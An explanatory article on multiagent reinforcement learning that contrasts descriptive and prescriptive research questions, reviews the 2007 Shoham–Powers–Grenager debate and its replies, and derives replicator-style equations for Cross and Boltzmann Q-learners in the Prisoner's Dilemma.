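# Descriptive and prescriptive questions in multiagent learning: what happens when agents use a given learning rule

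## Learning agents, games and the two questions

Multiagent learning is learning by several agents at once, where each agent's best behaviour depends on what the others are learning. The agents can be people, animals, firms or computer programs. Examples include drivers merging onto a motorway, trading programs in an electricity market and robots sharing a warehouse floor. Game theorists began studying the subject in the early 1950s. Computer scientists joined them in large numbers only in the 2000s, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

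Researchers in multiagent learning study two questions. The prescriptive question is how an agent, or a team of agents, should learn or act. The descriptive question is what happens to the group when every agent follows a particular learning rule. For example, a firm that wants its pricing program to earn more has a prescriptive question, while a competition authority that wants to know where prices end up when every firm runs such a program has a descriptive one. The difference matters a good deal in social dilemmas, where all agents do better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect, out of temptation or fear.

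### Agents, policies and learning rules

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes an agent as an entity that receives information about the state of its environment and chooses actions to influence that state. The agent's goal is usually defined by a reward, a number it receives after each action and tries to accumulate over time.

A policy maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A learning rule is the procedure an agent uses to change its policy in response to experience. For example, "always defect" is a policy, while "do more of whatever has been rewarded" is a loose learning rule. That rule may lead the agent to always defect or to adopt a quite different policy, depending on what it experiences.

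Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, is a standard example. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number is its current estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions from then on. After each step the agent corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

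- s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it got, and s′ the state it landed in.
- maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the new state, over all the actions a′ available there.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the future counts. A reward one step away is worth γ times the same reward now.
- α, the learning rate, also lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence.

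The bracketed term is the error in the old estimate, judged by the latest step. Suppose the old estimate is 10, the reward is 4, the best estimate in the new state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The step then gives a value of 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13, so the error is 3 and the estimate rises by 0.1 × 3 to 10.3.

The update does not specify how the agent picks its actions. Commonly, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, so that it keeps trying actions with low estimates, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

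Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that α shrinks at a suitable rate. The successive values of α must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, which holds if α is 1/k at the k-th update of an entry. Practitioners often keep α constant anyway, because agents learn slowly when α shrinks this way.

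### Games and social dilemmas

Game theory supplies the environments. In the simplest kind, the matrix game, two players choose an action at the same moment and a table gives each player's payoff. With the two actions "cooperate" and "defect", four payoffs describe a symmetric game. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation payoff, which a player gets by defecting against a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff, which the cooperator gets in that case. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

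1. R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. 2R > T + S, so two players cannot do as well by taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
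| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Greed and fear are both present, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Two milder dilemmas each have only one of them. In Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), a player gains by defecting against a cooperator but not against a defector. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), a player does not gain by defecting against a cooperator, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

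A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, because defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Stag Hunt has three equilibria, in which both players cooperate, both defect, or both randomise.

In a repeated game, the same players play the same matrix game repeatedly, and a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Tit-for-Tat, for instance, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Such strategies make the distinction between a policy and a learning rule less clear, since reacting to the past is a sort of learning.

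Repetition also changes which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Continued cooperation gives each player a discounted reward of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/3. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at any γ. Folk theorems generalise this: if the players are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria for nearly any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. Knowing the equilibria of a repeated dilemma is therefore little help in predicting where two actual learners will end up.

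Equilibrium can also be a poor guide to action. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) give the half-serious example of Rock-Paper-Scissors tournaments. The game's only equilibrium is to choose at random, but a player who did that would not expect to win a tournament. The winner of a 2005 tournament in Toronto, which had 495 entrants, claimed to read opponents' minds. Shoham and his co-authors grant that equilibria become more instructive the simpler the game is and the longer the players repeat it.

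A Markov game, or stochastic game, adds a changing state. The players' joint action determines each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. For example, if two foragers strip a patch of food, they may find it bare on their next visit. A Markov game is a repeated game if it has only one state, and it is the ordinary problem to which Q-learning's guarantee applies if it has only one agent. Leibo and colleagues use Markov games to define sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating and defecting are whole policies that agents must learn.

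### When the others learn too

The easiest way to apply Q-learning to a game is to give each agent its own table, with entries only for its own actions. Such an agent is an independent learner. It treats the other learners as part of its environment and does not model their learning.

The outcome of an agent's action depends on what the other agents do at the same moment, so the probabilities it faces are averages over their current policies. When the others learn, their policies change, and the same action in the same state starts to have different consequences, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

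In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a change in the partner's play can make a Q-learner's table rank the two actions wrongly. Let p be the probability that the partner cooperates. Looking one round ahead, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, so defecting is always better by exactly 1. With a partner who cooperates nine times in ten, the two actions are worth 2.7 and 3.7. If the partner then drifts to cooperating one time in ten, they are worth 0.3 and 1.3. But a Q-learner corrects only the entry for the action it has just taken. If it last tried cooperating when the partner was mostly cooperating, and has been defecting since the partner changed, its table may hold 2.7 for cooperating and 1.3 for defecting. It will then switch to cooperating because the first estimate is out of date.

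In other games, the best action changes with the other agent's behavior. In the Stag Hunt above, cooperating is worth 4p and defecting 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better only when p is above one half. Two learners can move away from the good equilibrium because each finds that cooperating has been risky and does less of it, which makes it riskier for the other.

The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that the non-stationarity comes from the structured learning of the other agents, not from a random process that a learner could easily approximate. Unlike random disturbances, the other agents' learning does not average out over time, and it responds to the agent's own past behavior.

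The single-agent guarantee therefore no longer holds. Existing convergence proofs for several learners cover only restricted games and mostly particular algorithms, and some cover only games with two agents and two actions. Independent learners can still do well in practice. Albrecht and colleagues point to a 2021 benchmark in which independent learners were often competitive with far more elaborate methods, but the agents shared a common reward, so the benchmark is weak evidence about dilemmas.

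Whether non-stationarity is a problem depends on the question. It is an obstacle for someone designing an agent. Leibo and colleagues, who wanted to model real dilemmas, call it "a feature, not a bug", because people and animals also face others who are learning. They likewise present independence as a form of bounded rationality, in that their agents do not reason about one another's learning.

Much of this research uses self-play, in which all agents use the same learning rule. They need not share a policy, and two Q-learners with different experiences can behave quite differently. (In work on chess and Go, "self-play" usually means, more narrowly, that a single policy trains against itself.) Self-play greatly simplifies the analysis. Shoham and colleagues noticed that most results in the literature concerned self-play, usually between two agents, and wondered whether there was any reason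 for this beyond technical convenience.

### One game, two answers

Shoham and colleagues also give a small game that clearly separates the two questions. The row player chooses Up or Down, the column player chooses Left or Right, and the row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down pays the row player 1 more than Up in either column. Now the two play repeatedly, and the row player learns only which of its actions pays more. If the column player starts by choosing at random, Up averages 2 and Down averages 3, so the row player moves to Down. Against Down, the column player earns 1 from Left and nothing from Right, so it moves to Left. The row player now earns 2 a round. It may still try Up now and then, but the column player is still playing Left, so a single Up pays 1 and confirms that Down is better.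 The pair stays at Down and Left. This account is descriptive because it states what path the two policies take (their learning dynamics) and where that path ends, given these ways of learning.

A row player who keeps playing Up does better. It earns only 1 a round at first. But against a steady Up, the column player gets nothing from Left and 2 from Right, so it will switch to Right if it adapts at all. From then on the row player earns 3 and the column player 2, and both are better off than at Down and Left. The row player has taught the column player to play Right by repeatedly choosing an action that looks worse in every round. Playing Up repeatedly is a prescription for the row player, and Shoham and colleagues conclude from it that learning and teaching are inseparable when others are learning too.

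If the column player needs k rounds to switch, the row player gets 1 less in each of those rounds than it would by staying at Down and Left, and 1 more in every round afterwards. Teaching therefore benefits the row player overall when γᵏ is greater than one half. With γ at 0.99, this holds for up to 68 rounds of teaching, and with γ at 0.9, for up to six.

The two answers are consistent. A row player who simply follows the better-paying action ends up with 2, and a row player facing this opponent should hold out for 3. The prescription depends on a description of how the column player learns. Against someone who always plays Left, persisting with Up just loses 1 a round. Against someone who counts past moves and responds to their frequencies, always playing Up isn't the best plan either. Right is the better reply as soon as Up makes up more than a third of the moves, so a row player who plays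 Up just over a third of the time can earn nearly 3.67.

According to Leibo and colleagues, most earlier work on Markov games addressed the question "what should each agent do?" They wanted to know instead "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?"

Prescriptions also vary with how much the designer controls. In *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, Tuyls and Stone distinguish designers who control one agent, designers who control all the agents, and designers who control no agents but set the rules of their interaction. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a designer of one agent wants the highest total payoff for that agent, while a designer of both may aim for steady mutual cooperation.

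*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies gradient ascent, a learning rule that changes a policy in small steps in whichever direction most increases the agent's own payoff. Pairs of such learners typically end up in mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Earlier researchers had responded by redesigning the learner, for example so that it anticipates its opponent's learning. The 2026 paper keeps the same rule but puts many learners with different learning rates into one population, and finds that they can escape mutual defection. This finding answers a descriptive question about what such a population does, but anyone who gets to choose the learning rates could also use it as prescriptive advice.

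Shoham and colleagues used "descriptive" differently. They sorted the field into five research agendas, and their descriptive agenda concerns how people, animals and organisations actually learn.

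## What "descriptive" has meant and which learning rules deserve study

### From four problems to five agendas

The five agendas grew out of a list of four that Shoham and colleagues drew up in 2003 in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (not the 2023 survey with the same main title). The 2003 paper is a critical survey of the couple of dozen papers in which AI researchers had tried to extend Q-learning to games. Those researchers had done well with zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and with games in which all players receive the same payoff. In a zero-sum game, for instance, an agent can replace the maximum in the Q-learning update with the best payoff it can guarantee itself against any opponent.

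Other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, were harder to handle. In Nash-Q, the best-known attempt, the agents treat their current Q-values as the payoffs of a game and update towards a Nash equilibrium of that game. But a game can have several equilibria, and the agents then need outside help to settle on the same one. The convergence proof also applies only if the games closely resemble the two easy kinds at every stage of learning. Shoham and his co-authors could not identify a question that Nash-Q was supposed to answer.

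So they proposed four questions that they considered well defined. The descriptive one was how humans learn alongside other learners. The other three were prescriptive. A designer in charge of many agents may want a learning procedure for each that leads the group to an optimal policy. A theorist may want to know which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another. And someone building a single agent may want the best learning rule for it, given a fixed class of other agents. The authors considered this last question the most suitable for AI.

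By 2007 the list had five entries.

| Agenda | Question | A study succeeds if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | How can a learning process compute properties of a game, such as its equilibria? | the process finds them, even if faster methods exist |
| Descriptive | How do natural agents learn among other learners? | a formal model agrees with the behaviour of people, animals or organisations |
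| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | no agent gains by switching to another rule alone |
| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should several agents with a common goal learn? | their joint policy achieves a high value for the computation, communication and time it takes |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent act to obtain a high reward? | it earns a high reward against a well-chosen class of opponents |

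The computational agenda was new. Its standard example is fictitious play, in which each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best reply to their frequencies. The mathematician George Brown proposed it in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. Shoham and colleagues also moved the question about rules in equilibrium out of the prescriptive group and into its own agenda, which they called "normative" for lack of a better label. They knew of only one example of such work.

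The descriptive agenda also grew. In 2003 it concerned humans, and by 2007 it included animals, organisations, and models of large populations if researchers intend the models to represent populations. The authors also became less critical of independent Q-learning. Their 2003 survey called it "unmotivated", because each agent's estimates ignore what the others do and because taking the maximum over its own actions no longer makes sense. In 2007 they accepted that it can be justified when the other agents' behaviour is stationary, but warned that it can fail when those agents adapt.

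The same learning rule can belong to several agendas, and its merits depend on the agenda. If fictitious play takes thousands of rounds to approach an equilibrium, that slowness is a defect when the rule is used for computation, but when the rule is used to model people, it is a defect only if people learn faster.

### The complaint about arbitrary rules

Shoham and colleagues called for clearer questions in response to a specific practice. Researchers would define a learning strategy, let it play against itself, and analyse whether play converged to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game (a single round). Shoham and colleagues concluded that this is "not well motivated" in itself, objecting to both the convergence criterion and the choice of learning rule.

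Judging learning rules by whether play converges to equilibrium gives little weight to what the agents earn. Suppose two learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma settle into mutual defection, earning 1 point each per round. They pass the test because they have reached the stage game's equilibrium, while two learners who come to reciprocate fail it despite earning 3 each. Shoham and his co-authors noticed that most results in the literature concerned the play that agents converge to rather than their payoffs, and asked whether anyone should be disturbed if a process does not reach equilibrium.

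As for the choice of rule, they wrote that the descriptive agenda, taken seriously, requires "strong justification" of the learning dynamics under study. Laboratory experiments are one source of justification. An accepted ideal of human reasoning might be another. In Kalai and Lehrer's model of rational learning, for example, a player starts with probabilities over the opponent's possible strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule after every round. Anyone who accepts Bayesian reasoning as an idealised picture of human decisions has some reason to study that model. (Shoham and his co-authors doubted that the usual arguments for Bayesian reasoning carry over to players who react to each other.)

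They also explained the habit. Equilibrium is the central notion of game theory, but it includes no account of how players reach it. Any process that converges to equilibrium would help fill this gap, so theorists are tempted to prove convergence first and not ask too closely whether anybody learns that way. In the 2003 survey they had described the difficulty as the lack of an agreed, objective criterion for judging whether a learning process is reasonable.

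### What the replies added

The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 with several replies. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, strongly endorsed the complaint. They saw no point in analysing the convergence of arbitrary rules, and said that convergence to equilibrium should not be the main reason for interest in a rule. They argued that a researcher should have some reason to think that the rule plausibly approximates behaviour in a case of interest.

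Fudenberg and Levine explained that economists study learning in games mainly to describe and predict behavior. Besides matching experimental data round by round, economists want to know whether play in a given game will come to look like an equilibrium, which equilibrium it will be, and what to expect if play never settles. That is why Fudenberg and Levine had little use for the normative agenda. Assuming that everyone's learning rules start out in equilibrium with one another leaves unexplained how the rules reached that equilibrium.

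Fudenberg and Levine also disagreed with Shoham and his co-authors about the Rock-Paper-Scissors tournaments. Shoham and his co-authors were concerned with how to win, while Fudenberg and Levine considered the winner's strategy irrelevant and asked whether the population of entrants as a whole resembles an equilibrium. It might do so even if each entrant follows a quite predictable strategy, because the mixture of strategies can leave no way to do better on average.

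Fudenberg and Levine nevertheless expected prescription and description to be connected. People's rules for learning in games have evolved over a long time, so a rule that serves its user well may also be one that people use. They had already applied this idea to universal consistency, a property they wanted in a good rule. In the long run, a universally consistent rule earns at least as much as the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual frequencies of play. Exact fictitious play lacks this property. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent who knows that a player uses it can work out the player's next move and beat it nearly every round, although some fixed action would have at least broken even. A smoothed version, which plays the better-looking actions more often but not always, can have the property. This had suggested to them that smoothed fictitious play would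 also describe people better.

The argument gives a reason to test a rule on people, but it can't replace the test. It depends on selection having worked on situations like the game under study, and a habit that works well among neighbours may do badly in an anonymous market. Conversely, Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, noted that an algorithm designed to do well need not mimic how humans or animals learn.

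The setting also affects which rules are plausible. Two people who play each other every day have reason to try to influence each other's future play. In a large population of strangers who meet at random, a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again soon, or anyone whom that opponent has met. Fudenberg and Levine pointed out that considering only the current round is then approximately optimal, provided the population is large enough given how patient the players are. A simple rule that doesn't try to influence opponents' future play may therefore be reasonable in such a population but implausible for two people who play each other every day.

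Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, reached much the same view from experiments. They found that rules without foresight predict human play surprisingly well in many games, but not when the same two people play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly.

Sandholm wanted more work on which classes of rules really model how multiple humans or animals learn, and described the descriptive agenda as "in a way, circular". Presumably he meant that researchers care where a rule leads because people use it, but their main evidence that people use it is that it leads to the behavior people show. He also saw a benefit, since researchers can use the agenda to verify learning models. For example, if a rule predicts that cooperation will decline in a game, but cooperation rises when people play it, then people are not using that rule.

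A match between a learning rule's predictions and observed behavior is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a different rule might have predicted the same behavior. Fudenberg and Levine remarked that many plausible learning models behave so similarly in simple settings that they are hard to distinguish experimentally. It helps to fit a model on one set of games and then predict play in another, as Erev and Roth did.

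In their reply, *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Tuyls and Parsons (2007) accepted the five agendas but doubted that all work could be sorted into them. They compared the field to a lamb stew, in which every ingredient has taken on the flavour of the others, and argued that the most interesting work often combines agendas.

Their own field, evolutionary game theory, is a good example. Its main tool is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average and shrinks if it earns less. Parsons and two colleagues had earlier used it to compare two kinds of auction with ten traders each. The traders could choose between a bidding strategy that mimics human behaviour and one designed for automated trading. When the auctioneer matched buyers and sellers only at set times, an even mix of the two strategies ended with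 every trader using the automated one. When a match could happen after every new offer, the same starting mix ended with every trader using the one that mimics humans.

The auction study computes a property of a game, describes a process of adaptation, and could help a designer choose between auctions. It also assumes that traders pick from a handful of established strategies, which Tuyls and Parsons acknowledged is open to dispute. They placed the core of multiagent learning where the computational, descriptive and non-cooperative prescriptive agendas overlap, which means computing what happens among real rather than idealised agents who mostly pursue their own payoffs. They argued that the more agendas a piece of work contributes to, the more its authors need to say which ones.

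Stone (2007), *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the whole discussion stayed too close to game theory. In robot soccer, Stone's example, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must choose among continuous actions ten times a second with incomplete information. This can in principle be written as a game, but the methods of the time offered little hope of finding an equilibrium or any other optimal solution. Stone thought it an open question how, and perhaps whether, multiagent learning could be usefully applied to such problems.

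Stone also objected to the claim that there is no prior reason to expect single-agent methods to work among several learners. He replied that there is no prior reason to expect them to fail either, and that they may be useful as a first attempt. This is a modest defence of independent learners as an engineering method, and it is not evidence about whether anyone in nature learns that way.

### The conditional question of 2017

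A rule that works well for one agent can work badly when every agent follows it. The 2003 survey gives an example from Chicken, with slightly different payoffs from the version given earlier. If both players yield, each gets 2, and if both dare, each gets 0. If only one dares, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. The best plan against an opponent who learns one's strategy and plays the best reply is to dare in every round, since the opponent will learn to yield. Stone pointed out that if two such "bully" agents play each other, neither ever yields, so both get 0 in every round.

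This last observation is about what happens if both players follow a certain rule, and none of the five agendas has a clear place for it. It isn't advice, and it doesn't depend on any natural agent behaving like a bully. The two bullies are also not in equilibrium, since either would earn 1 by yielding.

Leibo and colleagues asked in 2017 what social effects follow when agents use a given learning rule. They cited the 2007 article and called their view descriptive, but they did not ask how natural agents learn. The answer to their question has the form "if every agent in this environment follows rule L, the group ends up at outcome O." A proof or a simulation can establish such a statement even if nobody has ever followed L.

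Leibo and his co-authors had each agent learn independently with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values otherwise stored in a table. They gave several reasons for this choice, some stronger than others.

One is their defence of non-stationarity as a feature the model shares with real environments. In their terms, each agent's experience may be non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and action no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next. This defence is a good reply to a designer who wants the convergence guarantee back, but it is a weak reason for using deep Q-networks, because any learning rule would make the environment non-stationary for the other agents.

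Their appeal to bounded rationality has a similar weakness. Real agents don't reason endlessly about one another's learning, but ignoring it altogether is only one of many ways to fall short of perfect rationality. The authors say they made this assumption to keep learning tractable, and that planning-based methods could in principle remove it.

Only the argument from habit is specific to the kind of learning rule that Leibo and his co-authors used. The error term in the Q-learning update is a temporal-difference error. They cite evidence of temporal-difference predictions in the brain, and note that researchers consider this class of algorithm a candidate theory of how animals learn habits. They also say that their model addresses only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit", as opposed to conscious deliberation.

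This is the kind of justification the 2007 article demanded, but it is incomplete. Sandholm had asked for rules that model several humans or animals learning together, and a learning signal in a brain does not show that a rule does this. The theory also applies to a broad class of algorithms, whereas a simulation needs one algorithm with specific settings, some of which affect the results. In the 2017 experiments, for example, agents with a larger store of past experience to train on were less inclined to defect, and the theory of habit does not determine how large that store should be.

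The 2007 complaint about judging learners by whether they converge to an equilibrium of a stage game largely does not apply to the 2017 question. Leibo and his co-authors instead measured what the agents did to each other, such as how aggressive they became, and how this changed with the environment. Shoham and colleagues also expected that some work would fall outside their five agendas. They wrote that either the field needed more categories or such work needed better grounding, so they had invited new questions with a clear motivation.

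The complaint about arbitrary rules still applies even when the results about them are true. Stating a result conditionally answers the objection that nobody learns that way, but does not explain why the result is worth knowing. There are endlessly many rules, each with its own true conditional statements, so a researcher needs a reason to study some rather than others.

The protection also ends when a researcher applies the result to people. Going from "if every agent follows L, the group ends up at O" to "this group will end up at O" requires the further premise that the group's members follow L or something close enough to it. Whether they do is the descriptive question in its 2007 sense, and answering it takes separate evidence. If a small change in the rule leads to a different outcome, the members may have to follow L very closely. Leibo and colleagues moved towards claims about people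 when they called their models more realistic than matrix games and suggested that the effects they found may matter for informed policy-making on real dilemmas.

They also presented deep Q-networks as a way to find the equilibria of games that are too complex for the usual methods. That goal belongs to the computational agenda, where success means reaching an equilibrium, which independent learners are not guaranteed to do in general. A simulation that didn't reach equilibrium would have failed to compute one, but it could still correctly describe what those learners do.

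### Four reasons to study a rule

The most direct reason to study a learning rule is that people or animals use it, and a researcher predicting what a group of people will do can hardly ignore that. Evidence that they use the rule has to come from a setting like the one being studied, because the same person may learn one way among strangers and another way with a regular partner. This is a problem for much of the work on social dilemmas, which often has the same two agents interact for a long time. Teaching and reciprocity are most worthwhile in such settings, and Erev and Roth found that rules without foresight fail there.

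The 2017 agents were in this position, since the same two met repeatedly throughout training. A deep Q-learner takes delayed rewards into account, so it has more foresight than the rules Erev and Roth discussed, but it does not account for how its own play will change what its partner learns.

A different reason to study a learning rule is that deployed machines use it. The descriptive agenda of 2007 was about natural agents, but a firm's pricing program learns in whatever way its programmers chose. Someone with access to the code can read the rule instead of inferring it from behaviour, which avoids Sandholm's circle. Independent Q-learning may be poorly motivated as a design for games, but if many firms install it anyway, a competition authority needs to know how it affects prices.

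A study of a learning rule describes a product only if the product uses the same rule with similar settings and is still learning while in use. These conditions are often hard to check from outside. If the product was trained beforehand and then fixed, the question becomes what happens among fixed policies. Rival firms may also run different programs, in which case a result from self-play does not describe their market.

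Often nobody knows which rule the agents use, so a result is more useful if it holds for many rules. Sometimes rules that look quite different can be shown to behave alike. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of fictitious play and a process in which members of a large population switch, a few at a time, to the best reply to current play. In the long run, the two follow the same path at different speeds.

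To see why, let x be the frequency with which the opponent has made some move in t rounds. After one more round, the frequency changes to

x + (m − x) / (t + 1)

where m is 1 if the opponent made that move and 0 if not. The new observation pulls x towards m, as the switchers pull the population's average towards the current best reply, but each pull is weaker than the last by a factor of about t/(t + 1). Fictitious play therefore moves at a steady pace only if one measures time by the logarithm of t. Suppose the population switches at a rate of one per unit of time, so that after three units only about 5% of its members have not yet had a chance to switch. Fictitious players need about twenty times as many rounds to get equally far, for instance from round 100 to round 2,000, when the first 100 rounds make up 5% of the record. A conclusion about where play ends up can hold for both processes,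 while a conclusion about how long it takes cannot.

Similarly, the replicator dynamic can approximate the behaviour of people who learn by a certain kind of reinforcement. But "many rules" has to mean many different kinds of rule, because researchers can easily pick a family whose members all share the assumption that produces the result. In the game where the row player can teach the column player to play Right, any row player that just shifts towards the action with the higher payoff ends up at Down, whether it uses a table, counts past moves or follows a gradient. Checking fifty such rules would give the same answer every time, even though a row player with enough foresight would keep playing Up.

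Finally, a researcher may study a rule because it isolates one mechanism, much as a physicist studies motion without friction. The rule then need not describe how anyone actually learns. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, for example, agents learned to attack each other when food was scarce, even though they received no reward for causing harm. Their two main games could also both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma when written as payoff tables, but the agents' learning went differently in each because cooperation was harder to learn than defection in one game and easier in the other. How hard the policies are to learn can therefore matter even when the payoff tables have the same structure.

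This is the easiest of the four reasons to claim, because even a theorist who picked an arbitrary rule and proved that it converges can say that the proof isolates a mechanism. The claim becomes informative when the researcher names the mechanism in advance, removes or varies it while holding the rest fixed, and finds that the outcome changes. Even then, the result only shows what can happen. If agents without spite learn to fight over scarce food, spite is not necessary for such fights, but it may still cause most such fights among people.

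## Mathematical evidence on what simple learning rules do to cooperation

In a small enough game, researchers can sometimes prove where a learning rule leads without running the agents. They usually turn the rule into an equation of motion, which describes how fast and in which direction each agent's policy changes from any starting point. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, this takes only a few lines.

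### From an update rule to an equation of motion

Cross learning is about the simplest reinforcement rule there is. The agent keeps no estimates, only a probability for each action. After each round it makes the action it has just taken more likely, in proportion to the reward. Let x be its probability of cooperating and α a small step size. If the agent cooperates, x rises by α × reward × (1 − x). If it defects, x falls by α × reward × x. (The product α × reward must not exceed 1, or x could leave the range from 0 to 1.)

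What happens in any single round depends on luck, so the next step is to take an average. If the partner cooperates with probability y, cooperating earns 3y on average and defecting 1 + 3y, as before. The agent cooperates with probability x and defects with probability 1 − x, so the expected change in x is

α [ x × 3y × (1 − x) − (1 − x) × (1 + 3y) × x ] = −α x(1 − x)

The partner's probability y drops out because defecting pays exactly 1 more whatever the partner does. Now let α shrink, and count 1/α rounds as one unit of time. The agent takes more and more steps of smaller and smaller size, the luck averages out, and x follows

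dx/dt = −x(1 − x)

This is the replicator dynamic for this game. The same derivation shows that, in any matrix game, the probability of an action grows at a rate equal to that probability times the amount by which the action's expected reward exceeds the agent's average reward. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved the convergence for a version of a learning theory that Bush and Mosteller had published in the 1950s. Biologists had read x as the share of a population that cooperates, but with this result it can also be read as one agent's probability of cooperating.

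Under this equation, cooperation dies out unless an agent starts at exactly x = 1, in which case it never defects and so never receives the higher reward. The odds of cooperating, x/(1 − x), shrink by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. An agent that starts at x = 0.9 falls to 0.5 after 2.2 units and to 0.1 after 4.4, which is about 4,400 rounds if α is 0.001. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated pairs of Cross learners with steps of this size, and their paths closely followed the replicator equation.

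With large steps, learners can instead settle on cooperation. Suppose two Cross learners both start at x = 0.9 with α = 0.2. Whenever both cooperate, each gets 3, and x moves 60% of the remaining distance to 1. The chance that neither ever defects is about 71%. Defection would earn more, but cooperation still earns a reward, so a learner with large steps can become nearly certain to cooperate before it has tried defecting. With α = 0.001, the chance that neither ever defects is practically zero.

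### Adding exploration

In Boltzmann exploration, a Q-learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is its current estimate for the action and τ, the temperature, sets how much it explores. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate. With two actions, this means that

ln( x/(1 − x) ) = (Q_C − Q_D)/τ

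where Q_C and Q_D are the estimates for cooperating and defecting.

Suppose for the moment that the agent corrects both estimates after every round. Each moves towards the action's expected reward plus a discounted future term. That term is the same for both actions, so it cancels from the difference, which moves towards −1. Translated back into x, this gives

dx/dt = −(α/τ) x(1 − x) − α x(1 − x) ln( x/(1 − x) )

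The first term is the replicator dynamic again. The second comes from exploration and pulls x towards one half. They balance where ln(x/(1 − x)) = −1/τ, that is, at

x = 1/(1 + e^(1/τ))

At temperature 1, each agent settles at cooperating with probability x ≈ 0.27, and at temperature 0.5, with probability x ≈ 0.12. Each then earns an average of 1 + 2x per round, or about 1.54 and 1.24 respectively, compared with 1 for mutual defection. The cooperation is accidental, since neither agent responds to what the other does and either would earn more by cooperating less.

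### Where real Q-learners depart from the equation

An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. Kaisers and Tuyls pointed out in 2010 that the published derivation had overlooked this. They proposed "frequency-adjusted" Q-learning, in which the agent makes larger updates to its estimates for actions it seldom chooses. This compensates for the missing updates and brings the agent's behaviour into line with the equation. The change is sensible for a designer, who can choose the learning rule, but the equation still does not accurately describe ordinary Q-learners.

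Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, instead changed the equation so that the step size for each estimate is α times the current probability of the action, because the agent updates each estimate with that probability. They used a slightly harsher dilemma, with a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4, in which the rest point at temperature 1 is x ≈ 0.23. Their correction does not move the rest point, but the agents may no longer reach it.

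If the agents don't value the future at all (γ = 0), they settle at the rest point. With γ at 0.8, they behave very differently. In one run, two Q-learners that started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 soon appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation, and they kept it up for about two million rounds. Cooperation then collapsed, and after a phase in which one of them hardly cooperated, they went into an oscillation that never ended.

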